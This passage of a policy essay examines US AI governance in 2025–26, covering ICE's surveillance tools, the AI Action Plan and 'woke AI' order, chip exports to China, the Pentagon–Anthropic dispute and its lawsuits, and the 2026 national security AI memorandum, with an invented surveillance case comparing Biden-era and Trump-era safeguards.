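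According to FedScoop, eight months after the launch ICE had still not finished its AI impact assessment or its plan for monitoring harm. It also had no fail-safe and no way for a person to contest a match. Under M-25-21, ICE had to fix these problems by 3 April 2026 or stop using the app. After the deadline, FedScoop still described the app as in use, and the department had published no evidence that it complied.

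The department finally updated its inventory in late July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that it had filled in most of the missing entries, but that CBP had downgraded a tool for checking travelers' identities without giving a reason and erased what it had written about the safeguards. ICE relabeled its license plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked what had been happening between April and July with tools that had no documented checks.

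ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. This could be a success for the rules, but Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that ICE dropped the score because it had not been much help.

Outsiders know all this because agencies must publish inventories of their AI. Trump first ordered them in 2020 and Congress later required them by law, so a president cannot cancel them alone, as he can a memorandum. But the inventories do not stop agencies from sharing a tool more widely. In June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies so that they could check immigration status. According to Biometric Update, ICE appeared to be relying on existing privacy paperwork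 instead of a new public assessment.

The most serious allegation comes from a lawsuit described in *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents* (Fischler, 2026). The plaintiffs say that the Department of Homeland Security used technology to identify people observing immigration agents and then retaliated against them, for example by revoking their airport fast-track benefits. If they are right, the department used surveillance to punish people for exercising their rights, which is what American officials accuse China of doing. M-25-21 would not help the plaintiffs in court because, like M-24-10, it creates no rights for the public.

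### The Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, Trump's advisors published the plan he had ordered. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction, which begins by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They compared the AI race to the space race and argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Ford (2025) interprets this as a race against China.

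The plan has three pillars. Under innovation, the advisors wanted to remove regulations, encourage open models and speed up the use of AI in industry and government. Under infrastructure, they wanted faster permits for data centers and chip factories, and a bigger electric grid. The White House's summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, contrasts stagnant American energy capacity with China's rapid construction. Under diplomacy and security, they wanted to sell American AI to allies, counter Chinese influence in international bodies and enforce export controls more strictly.

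The AI Action Plan consists mostly of recommendations. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* counts 90 proposed actions and notes that the plan is not an executive order, though Trump signed three orders on AI the day it was released.

Sullivan had argued in 2024 that safeguards help agencies adopt AI faster. The Action Plan similarly said that some companies were slow to adopt AI because they lacked clear standards. But it praised OMB for "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration" on the government's own AI, as quoted in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

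### Free speech and "woke AI"

When the administration talked about liberty, it mostly meant free speech. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that foreign adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech, and he warned other governments against depending on technology from authoritarian states. He promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He also saw a threat of censorship from democratic governments. He criticized European rules on online content and objected to governments deciding which opinions count as misinformation.

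The authors of the Action Plan wrote that developers must build AI "with freedom of speech and expression in mind". They made three recommendations:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, should remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.
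- The government should buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".
- NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

The tests of Chinese models are the most clearly linked to actual censorship. In September 2025 the center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The finding is useful to people choosing a chatbot, but it does not affect what an American agency may do with AI.

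The AI Action Plan says much less about surveillance. It mentions the subject in a complaint that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for face recognition and surveillance. It promises to protect "civil liberties" in a passage on building the world's largest scientific datasets. It proposes no new limits on how American police or immigration officers use AI to watch people.

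In the White House's announcement of the plan, Sacks, Trump's special advisor for AI and crypto, said the country had to "avoid Orwellian uses of AI". That seemed to promise something broader than the plan, because "Orwellian" suggests state surveillance as well as state deception, and the plan deals mainly with deception. In a podcast interview later that year, Sacks described "Orwellian AI" as AI that distorts its answers and rewrites history to serve the people in power.

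On the same day, Trump turned the procurement recommendation into an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies may buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts and that do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor pays to shut the system down. Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems and let vendors show compliance by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

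In letters to AI companies that July, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, argued that the administration, in policing bias, was itself putting pressure on speech by using its power to push private firms toward its own political views. The order's wording gives him some support. It lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the suspect concepts and names only one side's ideas as dogma, which a neutral official would have no reason to do.

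Trump answered in the order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but has a duty as a buyer not to purchase models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The distinction is fair as far as it goes, since any customer can ask for accurate answers and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. But companies often sell the government and the public versions of the same model, and a firm that wants federal business may find it simplest to change the model for everyone. How much the order burdens speech therefore depends on whether officials are satisfied with disclosure or start judging individual answers.

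### Chip sales to China

The administration's position on chips has changed several times. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS had given a similar warning the previous October.

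Sales to China itself were more contentious. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), in the same month that Trump's advisors called for stricter enforcement of export controls.

Trump went further after meeting Xi Jinping later in 2025, saying he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip for training and running advanced AI. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications one by one, subject to security conditions, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff. The government approved sales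 to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for such sales in July 2025, saying the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Opponents wanted to preserve the American lead by denying Chinese laboratories computing power. Some also doubted that officials were reviewing the applications carefully. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

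Contrary to Lutnick's plan, the Chinese government restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first limited deliveries under Chinese import licenses followed in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By early November about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Beijing's reluctance weakens the argument about dependence, though Chinese companies clearly still wanted the chips.

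On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to Ya Libnan.

The administration had just tightened the rules in another way. Chinese companies could get around limits on shipments by renting American chips in data centers abroad. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American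 companies there. Eighteen months after dropping Biden's limits on third countries, the administration imposed its own on some of them. In its announcement, BIS (2026) cited threats to national security but not surveillance or human rights, which it had included among its reasons in 2022.

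## The 2026 memorandum that replaced Biden's national security rules

Biden's national security rules were still in force in late 2025, when the Pentagon began to argue about surveillance with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had supplied American defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms let the agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

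That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Five months later Trump signed his own memorandum on national security AI, and its contract terms seem to be a response to this dispute.

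### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed

Much of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic wanted a limit on autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and a mistake could be grave. It defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address.

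Officials can generally read a person's public posts without a warrant. No agency could once have hired enough analysts to read everyone's posts, which gave people some privacy even without legal protection, but AI now removes much of the need for analysts.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. This is a serious objection because commanders would not want to have to call a supplier during an attack.

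It applies less well to domestic surveillance. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If so, a written ban would seem to change little for the Pentagon. But "mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition, and Anthropic might have used the phrase to object to programs that government lawyers considered lawful. Both sides could oppose mass surveillance and still disagree about who gets to define it.

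On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had made a deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

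### Two courts and two answers

The law that Hegseth first cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon used a second law too, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so Anthropic sued in two courts in March.

Lin, in California, blocked the government's measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. The Pentagon's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say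 they were "very close" to a deal, which is odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the Pentagon. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it is a weaker reason to bar contractors from dealings with Anthropic that have nothing to do with the military.

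On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, ruling two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks they considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is a better argument than Michael's. Although Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, it decides how to train the next one. However, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it.

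At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That describes every large AI model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree. For now the Pentagon can keep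 removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Lin's ruling addresses the broader measures, including Trump's order to the civilian agencies.

Anthropic's supporters in its D.C. Circuit case included the ACLU, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Many worried about free speech and the government's power over its suppliers. The judges were deciding whether the Pentagon could blacklist a company, and did not have to settle which kinds of AI surveillance are lawful.

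### What Trump ordered in June 2026

Trump signed the 2026 memorandum on 5 June, while both cases were pending. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he blamed "previous administrations" for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the adoption of AI. Competitors, he wrote, were meanwhile using AI for military and intelligence purposes "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He did not name China, and neither had Biden in 2024. He organized his policy under four pillars:

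- **Adoption:** agencies must give their staff the most advanced AI models "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where that will not do.
- **Assurance:** they must test AI for security and reliability, and make sure that no company can disable it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
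- **Accountability:** they must not develop or use AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

Trump made commanders and agency heads responsible for the last of these. His wording is stronger than Biden's in one respect. The 2024 framework banned AI meant to "unlawfully suppress or burden" free speech, while Trump's ban on using AI to censor speech omits the word "unlawfully". But "censor" covers less than "burden", because people who stop posting when they think an agency is reading have not been censored.

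Like several of Biden's prohibitions, the memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance covers only what was already illegal. The ban on "unauthorized" surveillance adds a little, because an analyst who searched for a former girlfriend without approval would violate the memorandum even if no statute covered the search. But it does not restrain a program that the agency's leaders have approved. The White House left "unauthorized" out of its fact sheet and promised only that agencies would not conduct "unlawful surveillance against the American people".

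The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisors within 30 days. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that agencies will turn all four pillars into contract requirements.

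Trump's memorandum does not include the phrase "all lawful uses". Read narrowly, its ban on preventing the use of AI would still let a company put limits in a contract as long as it had no technical means of enforcing them, which was Anthropic's position. Officials could also read the ban more broadly and treat any such limit as a reason to end the contract. Few suppliers would want to risk that. The White House says eight leading AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, so a company that insists on limits can expect to lose the work to a rival.

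Trump also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", chiefly the 2024 framework. The rescission took effect immediately, but Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a replacement policy for AI in national security systems. A classified annex and a revised Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons were due by the same date. It is not clear whether officials met the deadline.

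The replacement policy could restore much of what Trump removed. He told its drafters to include reporting requirements and to make it as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the civilian rules, which require impact assessments and testing for high-impact uses. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that one of the two bodies writing the policy, the Committee on National Security Systems, was being set up again that month.

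### An invented case under both sets of rules

Suppose an intelligence agency uses an AI system to look for security threats among a million people in an American city. The system reads their public posts, lists their contacts abroad and gives each person a score. Analysts review the people with the highest scores and can recommend them for a watchlist. One of these people is a graduate student with a green card who criticizes American foreign policy online and calls relatives overseas every week.

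Under the 2024 framework, the agency would first have checked the list of prohibited uses, which barred it from targeting the student "based solely on" her posts, because they are protected speech. But the system also counts her foreign contacts, so the ban probably would not have applied. The agency's lawyers would also have had to consider whether foreign contacts were a proxy for ethnicity or religion, and whether that disadvantaged her unlawfully. They could well have let the program go ahead.

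The agency would then have had to presume that the system was high-impact, because it could classify someone as a security threat and so affect her immigration status or liberty. That would have triggered the minimum practices:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 memorandum alone |
|---|---|---|
| Written assessment of risks to rights | Required | None |
| Testing | In realistic conditions | For security and functionality |
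| Review by someone outside the development team | Where practicable | None specified |
| Listing in a yearly inventory | Sent to the national security advisor | None |
| Skipping a check | Written waiver, reported within three days | No waiver needed |
| Telling the student | Not required | Not required |

The written assessment matters because a system like this can work well and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 100 of the million residents are real threats, and the system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one percent of everyone else. That one percent is about 10,000 people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is a threat. Officials who had to write down the risks to innocent people would have found this hard to overlook. Under Trump's memorandum, they must check that the system is reliable, which he defined as able "to perform as required, without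 failure". A system that produces 10,000 false alarms could pass if the agency had decided this error rate was acceptable.

Other law would apply in both cases. The Constitution protects the student's speech, and a 1981 executive order requires intelligence agencies to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they collect information on citizens and permanent residents. But she would probably never learn about her score, so she would have little chance to challenge it. Her protection would depend mostly on someone inside the agency objecting. In 2024 that person could have pointed to a missing risk assessment, but under the 2026 text alone they would have to argue that the whole program was unlawful.

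### How much changed

EPIC thinks the loss is large. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls Trump's references to civil liberties lip service, because he gave agencies little information on how to protect them. The invented case supports EPIC's view, at least until a replacement policy takes effect.

EPIC also objected that Trump wrote of the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional rights and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. Trump could not take away those rights with a memorandum, and in the same passage he required agencies to respect the Constitution. But an analyst who reads that passage might conclude that the privacy rules do not cover a green-card holder. The 2024 framework avoided this problem by using the usual legal term, "U.S. persons".

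Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had stressed the importance of implementing Biden's memorandum, saw "more continuity than change" (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Writing with Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, he pointed out that both presidents made human commanders responsible for the use of AI, and that the Pentagon had been expected to update its weapons directive anyway.

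Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead describes a "decisive shift" from careful governance to fast adoption. That overstates the contrast, since Sullivan spent much of his 2024 speech urging agencies to move faster. Horowitz is persuasive about military policy, where the two memoranda have similar aims, but less so about domestic surveillance, because the detailed checks were most of what Biden had added to existing law there.

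Horowitz wrote that a system of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and his main doubt was whether anyone trusted this White House to do so. Biden's framework also relied heavily on the president's staff, but it made them keep records that a later inspector or congressional committee could ask for.

Nguyen was more favorable. He thought Trump had treated both speed and safeguards as requirements, and he approved of the government building its own capacity to test AI instead of relying on its suppliers. But he asked who has the authority to decide what surveillance is lawful: the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. Trump's contract terms make it harder for a company to decide, and courts seldom get to rule on a secret program, which in practice leaves the decision to the executive branch.

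This worries critics more because of an earlier memorandum, NSPM-7, which Trump signed in September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In it, Trump told the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate networks behind political violence, and said the ideas common to such violence include "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity." The ACLU and other critics objected that Americans have a right to hold these views and that investigators might treat dissent as a sign of terrorism.

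The administration says its targets are violence and the people who organize and fund it. Trump wrote that the violence is meant to silence opposing speech, and Kirk was speaking at a university when he was shot. Preventing such attacks is a legitimate aim. But an AI system searching for those ideas would find a great many people who have never planned any violence. NSPM-7 does not order such a search, but the 2026 memorandum covers the FBI and does not require it to assess the risks before trying one.

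Nguyen wanted Congress to write the accountability rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the next defense and intelligence bills. Horowitz also wanted Congress to pay close attention to the subject in its annual defense bill. A statute would be harder to undo than a memorandum, but a ban on "unlawful" surveillance would add little unless Congress also defined what is unlawful, including whether an agency may score a million residents based on their posts and phone calls.
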